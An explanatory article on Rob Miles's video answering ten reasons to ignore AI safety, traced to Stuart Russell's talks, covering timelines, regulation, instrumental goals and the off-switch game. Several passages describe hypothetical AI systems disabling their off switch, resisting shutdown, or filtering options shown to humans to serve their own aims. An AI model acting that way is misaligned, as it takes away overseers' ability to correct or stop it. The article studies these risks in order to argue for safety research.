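# Rob Miles's Video "10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety"

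## What is the video, and where did its ten reasons come from?

*10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety* is a 2020 YouTube video by Robert Miles, a British science communicator. The title is ironic, as Miles argues against ten reasons people give for not worrying that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could do enormous and perhaps irreversible harm. One viewer credited the list to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is working on AI safety as dangerous as ignoring it*. Russell had shown versions of the list in talks since at least 2016, under the equally ironic heading "Reasons not to pay attention".

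"AI safety" here means a field of research. Miles explained its purpose in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), an interview from the year after the video. He said that AI systems will probably become more powerful and take on more responsibility, and that nobody yet has "a convincing technical argument for why our systems actually are safe". Safety researchers try to do the technical work needed to produce one.

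### Miles and his channel

The video lasts 16 minutes and 29 seconds and is on *Robert Miles AI Safety*, Miles's YouTube channel. Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham, according to the notes for the podcast episode *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)*. Shapira says in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* that Miles left a PhD in 2011 to work on explaining AI safety. Many viewers first saw him on Computerphile, a much larger YouTube channel about computing. *Engineering Safe AI*, a talks.cam notice for a talk he gave in Cambridge, introduced him as a familiar face from that channel.

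Miles's own channel was fairly small when the video came out. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) records a $60,000 grant to Miles for making AI safety videos and helping safety organisations with communication. The fund's manager reused the reasoning from an earlier grant, according to which the channel averaged about 20,000 views a video and Miles's Computerphile appearances often passed 100,000. By March 2024, when the podcast episode about his educational work appeared, the channel had 145,000 subscribers and its most popular video had about 600,000 views.

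Miles makes the videos for the general public. The channel's description, as Upcarta reproduces it, begins "Videos about Artificial Intelligence Safety Research, for everyone" and includes a promise to put the science fiction aside. He still goes into detail, and told Clearer Thinking that people overestimate how much a presenter has to simplify and that there is demand for more detailed explanation. He wants each video to be the best one available on its subject, since otherwise he could recommend somebody else's. He says this makes him slow and that he often abandons a video partway through. He can work this way because grants and viewers' donations pay for the videos. He said YouTube is not a source of income for him.

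Miles also had a reason for choosing YouTube over a more respectable medium. He argued that people like to cite the most prestigious source they can plausibly claim, so someone who has watched a video about a book will often talk as though they had read the book. If he is right, videos shape opinion more than people's stated sources suggest, which creates an opportunity for communicators willing to accept the loss of status. The argument is plausible, though he offered no figures for it.

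### What the ten reasons are reasons against

Most AI systems have been narrow, meaning that they work within one kind of task. Miles's example was AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Anyone who plays AlphaGo will lose, but only a game of Go, because the program deals only with the board. **Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes AI that can do anything a human can do as the stated goal of the world's leading AI companies.

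**Superintelligence** is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. AlphaGo does not qualify because it can only play Go. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with a 2014 book of that name. Russell usually began his talks with a more modest premise, that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than humans because they will consider more information and look further ahead.

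The danger comes from **misalignment**, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want, rather than from anything in either definition. Russell's standard illustration is King Midas. In the Greek legend, a god offers Midas a wish, and he asks that everything he touches turn to gold. The god grants exactly what he asked for, so his food turns to gold too. Midas had stated an objective that left out most of what he cared about. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for a 2017 talk, Russell set Midas beside a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener wrote that if people hand their purposes to a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that they have put in "the purpose which we really desire".

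A mismatch matters more when a system is more capable. Miles said in the 2021 interview that a weak system can be misaligned without causing a huge problem. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, compared this to driving a car, where poor steering hardly matters at five miles an hour but the steering has to be superb at 150.

Russell thinks that the usual way of building AI invites Midas's mistake. In this approach, which he calls the **standard model** of AI, people build a machine that optimises a fixed objective they supply. Control theory, statistics, economics and operations research also take the goal as given and concentrate on how best to reach it. In a 2019 version of *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve *its* objectives, and beneficial to the extent that they can be expected to achieve *ours*. The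 standard model conflates the two, which does no harm while the objective is complete and correct, but Russell holds that people cannot write such an objective. Social media is a small-scale example, he says, because algorithms whose objective was to get more clicks learned to manipulate users' preferences.

The ten reasons are supposed to dismiss the view that AI may become more capable than people and that, if engineers keep building it by the standard model, it may be very good at achieving something nobody wanted.

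### Russell's list

Russell works in the field he criticises. He co-wrote the classic textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig and co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, as Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* notes. When his book *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, reviewers were interested in its author as well as its content. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called the book important partly "as an artifact", because it showed that top scientists now considered AI safety worth a book.

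The list is older than the book. Russell gave nine reasons in *AI: The Story So Far*, the slides for a 2016 talk. He first set out his premise, then the benefits of better AI (he mentioned an end to war, disease and poverty), and then what might go wrong. Before proposing anything, he answered the objections he expected from the audience. "It'll never happen" had its own slide, about a physicist's badly timed prediction. The other reasons each got a reply of a line or two.

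In January 2017 Russell showed the list again at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The list now had ten items, including a new one, "Don't mention risks, it might be bad for funding". Unlike with most of the others, a person could accept everything Russell says about the danger and still raise this objection. He also widened "You're just Luddites" to "You're just Luddites/anti-AI", and added Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, to the list of supposed Luddites in his reply. The slide after the tenth reason read "OK, I give in! Now what?", and Russell then presented his own research programme, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour.

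On the slides nobody in particular holds these opinions. That changed in 2019 with *Human Compatible* and with a magazine article based on one of its chapters. In the article, Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, attached names to several of the reasons:

- The claim that superhuman AI is impossible appeared in a report from AI100, a group that publishes assessments of the field. The report's authors wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not "even possible".
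- The comparison with overpopulation on Mars came from Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher.
- Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, likened people who fear AI to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis.
- The psychologist Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, both held that AI will not have drives such as self-preservation or a wish for power unless people build them in.

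Russell named no one for "we can always just switch it off", but described it as perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. The people he did name are useful evidence that he didn't invent the objections. Their arguments also lose a lot of detail in the one-line versions. Pinker, for instance, made the psychological claim that people who imagine AI seizing power are projecting a certain kind of male ambition onto intelligence in general, and "Don't put in 'human' goals" conveys very little of that.

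The article and the list do not match item for item. Russell took up some arguments in the article that are not among the ten, such as the writer Kevin Kelly's view that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. He left out the list's items on human-AI teams, the impossibility of controlling research, and the worry about funding. The 2019 slides omit the "Reasons not to pay attention" entirely. Russell used the space to discuss the difference between intelligent and beneficial machines, and in his summary he objected to the name of the field: "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI". Miles therefore revived a list that Russell had already dropped from at least one version of his talk.

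### From the slides to the video

The best text source for the reasons as the video gives them is *10 reasons to ignore AI safety*, a post on the Artificial Intelligence Blog. Its author put ten reasons to ChatGPT (GPT-4) and published the replies. The post credits the reasons to Russell and does not mention Miles. But it has the video's title, and its reasons are full sentences about AGI that do not appear on Russell's slides, so the author very probably took them from the video. The table compares them with Russell's wording from January 2017 and gives each reason's number in his list.

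| Blog post under the video's title | Russell's slides, January 2017 |
|---|---|
| 1. "We will never make AGI" | 1. "It'll never happen" |
| 2. "It's too soon to worry about AGI now" | 2. "It's too soon to worry about it" |
| 3. "Worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" | 3. "It's like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" |
| 4. "AGI won't have bad goals unless humans put them in" | 9. "Don't put in 'human' goals like self-preservation" |
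| 5. "We should have no explicit goals for AGI at all" | 4. "Just don't have explicit goals for the AI system" |
| 6. "there will be teams of humans and AIs cooperating" | 5. "Don't worry, we'll just have human-AI teams" |
| 7. "We cannot control research into AGI" | 6. "You can't control research" |
| 8. "You are just against AI because you don't understand it" | 7. "You're just Luddites/anti-AI" |
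| 9. "If there is a problem with AGI we will just turn it off" | 8. "Don't worry, we can just switch it off" |
| 10. "Talking about the risks of AGI is bad for business" | 10. "Don't mention risks, it might be bad for funding" |

If the post follows the video, Miles kept all ten of Russell's reasons and added none. He must also have worked from the 2017 list or a later one, because the 2016 version had no item about funding.

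Much of the rewording just makes the reasons clear to someone who has not seen the first half of Russell's talk. For example, the "it" in "It'll never happen" becomes AGI in the post, which shifts the claim slightly. Russell was presumably referring to his premise that machines will make better decisions than humans, whereas AGI by definition only has to match people. Somebody could expect AGI and still doubt that anything far beyond it will follow.

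A few of the changes affect the meaning of the reasons. The person in the post's eighth reason is ignorant of machines, whereas "Luddites" are hostile to them, and the two charges call for different answers. "Funding" has become "business", which moves the worry from researchers and their grants to companies and their customers. The reason about "human" goals is now about "bad" goals and has moved from ninth place to fourth. In Russell's order it came directly after "we can just switch it off", which made sense because both depend on whether a machine would have any cause to protect itself. In fourth place it is next to the proposal to give AI no explicit goals, so viewers meet the two suggestions about goals together, well before the off switch.

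## Is AGI impossible, too far off to worry about, or beyond anyone's control?

Four of the ten reasons are compatible with Russell's point about King Midas. A person who gives one of them can agree that a misaligned superintelligence would be a disaster, but say that nobody will ever build one, that it is too far off to think about, or that nobody could stop people from building it.

### "We will never make AGI"

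Russell answered this argument with an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, Lord Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, another physicist, Leo Szilard, thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction, in which a nucleus absorbs one neutron and gives off two, each of which can set off another nucleus. The process sustains itself and releases energy, and both nuclear reactors and atomic bombs depend on it.

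Rutherford knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, so the story is good evidence that an expert's "never" can be worthless as a forecast. That is enough to answer someone whose only reason for ruling out AGI is that eminent people do, but it doesn't show that AGI is possible. People remember Rutherford's dismissal because it was wrong, and rarely mention the many physicists who correctly dismissed perpetual-motion machines. The one-day gap also makes progress look faster than it was. Szilard had only an idea that day, and didn't know which element would make it work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

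Nuclear physics also offers an example of an alarming possibility that turned out to be false. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and a sceptic about AI risk, opened his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) with the physicists who were preparing to test the atomic bomb in 1945. Somebody asked whether the test could set the atmosphere on fire, since nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy if they fuse. The physicists at Los Alamos took the question seriously, did the analysis and decided that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI, and Cegłowski himself says the physicists could be confident because the laws governing nuclear reactions were fairly well understood.

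In his reply to the AI100 report, Russell said he thought it was the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He said the report gave no argument for the claim, and he suspected that its authors were uniting to defend their field against a perceived attack. He also asked what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain, which seems to me the decisive objection to the claim that AGI is impossible.

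The brain is an arrangement of atoms, and evolution produced it without a plan. Even Cegłowski lists the existence of thinking minds as the first premise of the argument he attacks, under the heading "Proof of Concept".

The AI100 report, though, refers to a "race of superhuman robots" like those in films. Someone could find that far-fetched and still expect AGI to run in a data centre, so Russell may have read too much into the sentence.

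*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) gives better arguments for scepticism. Trötzmüller interviewed 22 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. All of them doubted that AGI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought that the movement overrated AI safety. One argued that general intelligence requires capturing statistical relationships, as AI systems do, but also something else that evolution supplied. Since nobody knows what that is, the interviewee argued, better statistical learning is no sign that AGI is getting closer. Others thought that people would have to understand the brain first, or that transistors were running into physical limits and a mind on silicon would need too much power.

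These are serious arguments that AGI won't arrive soon, but they don't show that it never will. Researchers may find a missing ingredient or discover that they didn't need it. Engineers, for example, built steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat that explained them. One of the sceptics was sure that general AI would not stay impossible forever. Some of the examples are also out of date. An interviewee who doubted that a computer could handle a nuanced question suggested asking it when AGI would arrive, but current chatbots will discuss that at length and include reservations.

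### "It's too soon to worry about AGI now"

Russell usually answers the objection that AGI is too far off to worry about with an asteroid analogy. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in about fifty years (2066 in his 2017 slides, 2069 in his 2019 article). People would start a worldwide emergency project straight away rather than wait until the year before, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. When to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives.

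Preparing for AGI can be urgent even if AGI is probably decades away, because the preparation may take a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparation takes 15 years and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 30. If people wait 15 years because 30 sounds like plenty of time, they finish in year 30, and the chance that AGI arrives first is 50%. If they start today, they finish in year 15, and that chance falls to 25% if the 50% is spread evenly over the 30 years, or to about 29% if the risk is the same in each year that AGI hasn't yet arrived. More generally, if people wait *D* years and then work for *P* years, they finish too late whenever AGI arrives before year *D* + *P*.

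The asteroid comparison makes early preparation look easier than it is. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers know roughly what they have to deflect. But nobody knows when AGI might arrive, and early researchers may be preparing for the wrong kind of system. Someone who set out in 2005 to make AGI safe would probably not have planned for language models trained on much of the internet. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees raised a similar objection, suggesting that research into what AGI still lacks might do more good than trying to control a hypothetical superintelligence.

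Suppose, with the same numbers, that two-thirds of the work done in the first 15 years turns out to be useless. Those years then count as five, the remaining ten years of work follow at full speed, and preparation is complete in year 25. AGI arrives before then in about 42% of cases, compared with 50% for those who waited. Starting early still helps, but much less than before, and it doesn't help at all if all of the early work is useless.

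So what people work on matters a good deal. Russell conceded in his 2017 slides that controlling AGI is hard to work on directly, and proposed simpler projects such as intelligent personal assistants, smart homes, and simulated environments where simulated disasters can happen. Such work is useful even if AGI never comes. He argued that even systems well below human intelligence need to reflect people's values, and that companies have strong economic incentives to make sure they do. His example was software that labels photographs, where some mistakes are far worse than others.

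The force of the "it's too soon" objection also depends on how much is being proposed. Russell ended his book's chapter on the debate with a passage, quoted by Slate Star Codex, joking that sceptics and believers agree, since both want a couple of bright people to start on the preliminaries without any panic. "It's too soon" is a weak objection to such a small proposal. It would be a much stronger objection to halting AI research for decades based on a guess.

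### "Like worrying about overpopulation on Mars"

Andrew Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars adds ridicule to the argument that AGI is too far off to worry about. Overpopulation on Mars is a distant problem, and it would come from a project that hardly anyone expects to happen, which Russell thought explained much of the remark's appeal. He replied that people are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI, so the situation is more like spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe.

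Russell's version of the analogy answers the suggestion that the scenario is idle. Companies are trying to build AGI, and it is reasonable to ask what happens if they succeed. But Russell also replaced overpopulation with a lack of air, which is a different kind of danger. A Martian colony would take generations to become overpopulated, and the colonists could see it coming and would know far more about Mars than anyone on Earth does now. A lack of air would kill the first arrivals within minutes. Ng's analogy fits better if misalignment gets worse gradually, in systems that people can still correct, while Russell's fits better if the first sufficiently capable system is already beyond correction. Someone who shares Ng's view of AI could accept that companies are trying to build AGI and still expect there to be time to fix the problems after it arrives.

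### The timing objections in late 2026

When Ng made his remark, both sides were mostly arguing about something decades away. Some forecasters now think it is about a year away. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

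Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which means that ten months now yield what used to take seventeen. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

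They then projected the trend forward in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, put the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extrapolating from reports of how much AI increases researchers' productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

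The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because several of them rely on information about a single company. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, the group judged that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

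Even a reader who heavily discounts these forecasts can hardly say it is too soon to worry. By the group's own numbers, any safety measure that takes two years to prepare has at least a 35–65% chance of coming too late. To justify waiting, a person would need to be very confident that the forecasts are wrong, and past revisions in both directions don't support that confidence.

The strongest current case against this picture comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI capabilities to keep rising quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace at which society is transformed. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this view more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment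 Institute. There they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and rejected the picture of it as something like a separate species.

They also doubt that AI is close to doing research by itself. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks where success is easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with METR's estimate, since AI could greatly speed up a laboratory while people still choose the questions and judge the results. But it is a reason not to assume that AI will soon do those parts too.

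The two groups disagree most about where the danger would arise. Hospitals, regulators and slow-moving firms can delay AI's effects when those effects depend on people adopting it. They have much less influence over a company that uses AI internally to build its next AI. Lifland and colleagues fear this case most because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Kapoor and colleagues still want work to begin now on making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

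### "We cannot control research into AGI"

The best argument for this objection is competition. A company that slows down may lose to its rivals, and a country that restrains its companies may lose to another country. AI research is also easier to hide than a missile test, and its results can spread as software. Anyone who accepts all this could conclude that AGI is coming whatever people decide.

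The claim that nobody can stop AI research is a peculiar reason to ignore AI safety. If it is true, finding out how to make the resulting systems safe becomes more important. The objection works only against proposals to restrict research, and Russell proposed changing what researchers build.

He nevertheless disputed the premise in a January 2017 slide that read, "Yes, we can: we don't genetically engineer humans". But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

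Russell's example therefore failed if taken literally, but it is better evidence about control in general. Many laboratories had access to the technique, and very few people used it on embryos that they meant to bring to birth. The norm survived a violation, and the violator went to prison. According to Slate Star Codex, Russell's book, published after the scandal, pointed to the ethical agreements on gene editing. That argument is easier to defend than the claim that such editing doesn't happen.

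It is harder to say how much of this applies to AI. Edited embryos promised little profit and many people found the idea repugnant, whereas AI attracts the vast investment that Russell complained about in his answer to Ng. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children, but if Russell is right about superintelligence, one uncontrolled AI project could be catastrophic, so a system of control that works nearly all the time might still fail. However, training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which governments could monitor. An episode of Clearer Thinking with Malo Bourgon of MIRI covered chip tracking, inspections, limits on training, and the precedents of nuclear and chemical weapons. It also raised the possibility that resignation is part of the danger, since people who are sure that control is impossible will not try it.

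The United States offers a test of whether a government will try to control AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September 2026 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The Senate had proposals for an AI kill switch, a ban on superintelligence and a separate safety bill, but no timetable for a vote on any of them, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

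By early December there were three more substantial bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The government therefore has some control over releases without a statute.

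Only the SAFE AI Act, however, deals directly with AI research rather than the release of models. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let a federal AI centre, CAISI, limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican among its three sponsors, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it the day their article appeared, those measures would have started in June 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects AI researchers to overtake human ones. The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately.

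## Can we just give AI harmless goals, work alongside it, or turn it off?

A person who expects AGI soon may still think it will be easy to keep safe. They might argue that engineers could give it only harmless goals, or no goals at all, and that people could work alongside it and switch it off if it misbehaved.

### "AGI won't have bad goals unless humans put them in"

People often present this reason as a warning not to anthropomorphise AI. Pinker and LeCun both argue that people want to survive and to have power over others because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that a computer has no such ancestors. Pinker says people project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto AI. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador added that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do.

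Russell answers that leaving these drives out makes no difference, because a machine will acquire them as subgoals of whatever objective it has. An **instrumental goal** is a goal an agent pursues because it helps achieve another. In his 2017 slides, Russell named staying in existence and acquiring more resources as two instrumental goals that improve the odds of achieving any primary goal.

His standard example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Suppose it is sure to succeed if it stays on, but there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off first. It will succeed 80% of the time if it leaves the switch alone, and every time if it starts by disabling the switch. A machine that chooses whichever action makes success most likely will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death and places no value on survival itself.

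Russell used a harsher version in a 2019 exchange with LeCun, Zador and others, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. In it, the robot has a button that switches off the *human*, and pressing it is the best plan however small the chance that the human would interfere. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and he was right about the problem as he had defined it, in which pressing the button carries no penalty and always works.

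Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. If people stop the coffee robot in 30% of its attempts to disable the switch, it does better to leave the switch alone and accept the 20% risk. So the example shows that the robot has a reason to resist, but whether it does depends on how risky resisting is. Zador's objection is fairly reassuring about a clumsy household robot, but much less so about a superintelligence, which would be better at resisting without being stopped.

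LeCun's main reply was that engineers would add safeguards to the objective. A car without brakes would kill people, he said, but nobody is stupid enough to leave out the brakes. In the coffee example, a penalty for touching the switch would deter the robot from touching it if the penalty outweighed the 20 points. But the robot could still lock the person out of the kitchen, because the penalty would apply only to actions the engineers had thought of. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such caveats to add each one to the objective.

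LeCun thought that people could add the missing ones as problems appeared. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, which made the mistake and then corrected it. But its software had no way to resist the correction, so the case supports LeCun's optimism about systems that people can still change and is little evidence about a system that could prevent the change.

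LeCun also observed that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand, but not of an open-ended objective such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, where an AI can always gain more by continuing.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who moderated much of the exchange, suspected that the two sides disagreed partly about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misalignment, while Russell would not accept the remaining 0.1% risk when the stakes were existential.

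### Would a sufficiently intelligent machine know better?

Bostrom's **orthogonality thesis** is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is right, a machine clever enough to be dangerous won't necessarily work out the right goals for itself, as some people expect. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver. He traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume and says engineers working within the standard model take it for granted, since their learning algorithms accept any reward signal.

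The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set it, yet fail to understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell replies that the machine may understand this. If its objective leaves out what people are losing, their loss gives it no reason to stop. A con artist also understands what the victim stands to lose, and that understanding makes the fraud easier.

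Russell's reply refutes the claim that understanding people's values guarantees caring about them. But the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. Brooks could more easily defend the weaker claim that the methods people use to make a machine understand them will also tend to make it do what they mean.

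### "We should have no explicit goals for AGI at all"

Russell answers this suggestion with one line in his slides: "We need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel". A moving car without a steering wheel probably won't end up where its passengers wanted to go. But the comparison applies only if the car is moving. A system with no aims would not be dangerous in the way Russell describes, but it also couldn't run a company or plan a journey, because both require preferring some outcomes to others.

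Bengio has since proposed a more careful version. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he said that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, because goals could dangerously bias them by giving them drives and desires, according to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). Such a system could still be very useful, for example to forecast how a patient will respond to a drug. But somebody could connect it to a simple program that uses its predictions to find the action most likely to produce a given result, then carries out that action. The combination would have a goal even though the predictor had none. Bengio's proposal therefore also needs a way to stop people from building the combination, which would be tempting because it could do more work.

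Language models don't fit Russell's metaphor very well. Developers train them with explicit objectives, first to predict text and later to produce responses that score well, but nobody writes a goal into the finished model. Its aims, so far as it has any, are a by-product of training and may differ from what the developers were rewarding. In a sense, developers have already taken the advice to leave out explicit goals, yet a model working as a coding agent still pursues a goal, trying one fix after another until the program runs.

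Developers can influence how an AI behaves, but they can't see how that influence works inside the system. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher interviewed by Wiblin, said that with machine learning there is "very little ability to understand what is driving the machine at all". Harms still thinks the only safe design is an AI that has no opinion about how the world ought to be and defers completely to its human operators.

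Russell's own programme is closer to this reason than his one-line dismissal suggests. On a later slide in the same 2017 talk, he asks how to prevent a robot from disabling its off switch and answers, "robot isn't given an objective!" He means no *fixed* objective, since the robot in his programme starts out uncertain about what people want. Leaving out explicit goals could therefore be part of a solution, but making that work would take a lot of research, so it is a poor reason for ignoring AI safety.

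### "There will be teams of humans and AIs cooperating"

Russell's answer to this was "Value misalignment precludes teamwork". People on a team can divide up a job because each can rely on the others to use their discretion for the same purpose. Putting a person on a team with an AI doesn't create that shared purpose. Suppose an AI drafts ten plans for a new railway and a human picks one. This works well if the AI shares the human's aims. If it doesn't, it can leave out the plans that don't serve its own aims, and the human's choice among the ten makes little difference.

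"Precludes" is too strong, however, because people often cooperate with others whose interests differ from theirs. An employee may not care about the company's success, but wages, supervision and the threat of dismissal can keep the work useful. LeCun similarly said in the 2019 exchange that laws already restrain corporations and governments, which he regards as superhuman entities. He admitted that this sometimes fails.

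Human-AI teams depend on a person being able to check the AI's work and correct it. A person can do both when the AI writes routine letters, but as the work gets harder to judge, they may end up approving plans they don't understand, which contributes very little. Teams are therefore a reasonable safeguard while people can still evaluate what the AI does, but they don't remove the need to find out what goals the AI is pursuing.

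### "If there is a problem with AGI we will just turn it off"

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought that even then the human species should feel greatly humbled.

Russell says that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the off switch and taken steps to protect itself. He compares telling people to switch it off to telling them to beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. The advice is correct, but the hard part is following it against a better player. Anyone could defeat the real AlphaGo by unplugging it, because it deals only with the Go board. Russell's comparison applies to a machine that knows it has an off switch and has both a reason and the ability to protect it.

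LeCun doubted that even a very intelligent machine could be so secure. People could attack its physical hardware, and he noted that a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. He also thought that a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing power. Bengio thought Russell was worried that the second machine would be armed and might also be misaligned.

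A working off switch is useless if the people who control it don't want to press it. Russell said of Facebook's recommendation system that "we cannot switch it off", because it operates inside a corporation designed to maximise profit.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) uses a game between a robot and a human to study when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to the human. It aims to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows *U*. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the switch.

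A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and presses the switch if *U* is negative. Suppose the robot thinks that *U* is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3:

| Robot's choice | Expected value to the human | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | E[*U*] | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | E[max(*U*, 0)] | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

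Deferring is worth 3 more than acting because the human blocks the action in the 30% of cases where it would do harm. With a rational human, deferring is never worse on average than the alternatives, because it yields the larger of *U* and 0, which is never less than either one. The coffee robot treats the switch as an obstacle, but for the robot in this game, a human pressing the switch is good evidence that the action would have been a mistake.

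The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that *U* is +10, acting yields 9.8 and deferring yields 9.9. If it is certain, both yield 10 and the robot gains nothing by waiting. The model also leaves out any loss from waiting, so in practice a very confident robot might act because the human was slow to answer.

Human error is a bigger problem. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, whatever the stakes. Deferring then yields 5, which is better than acting. If the human is wrong 40% of the time, deferring yields only 3, and a robot acting in the human's interest will bypass the switch. The break-even point is 30%, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the robot is 99% sure, deferring is better only if the human is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car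 taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

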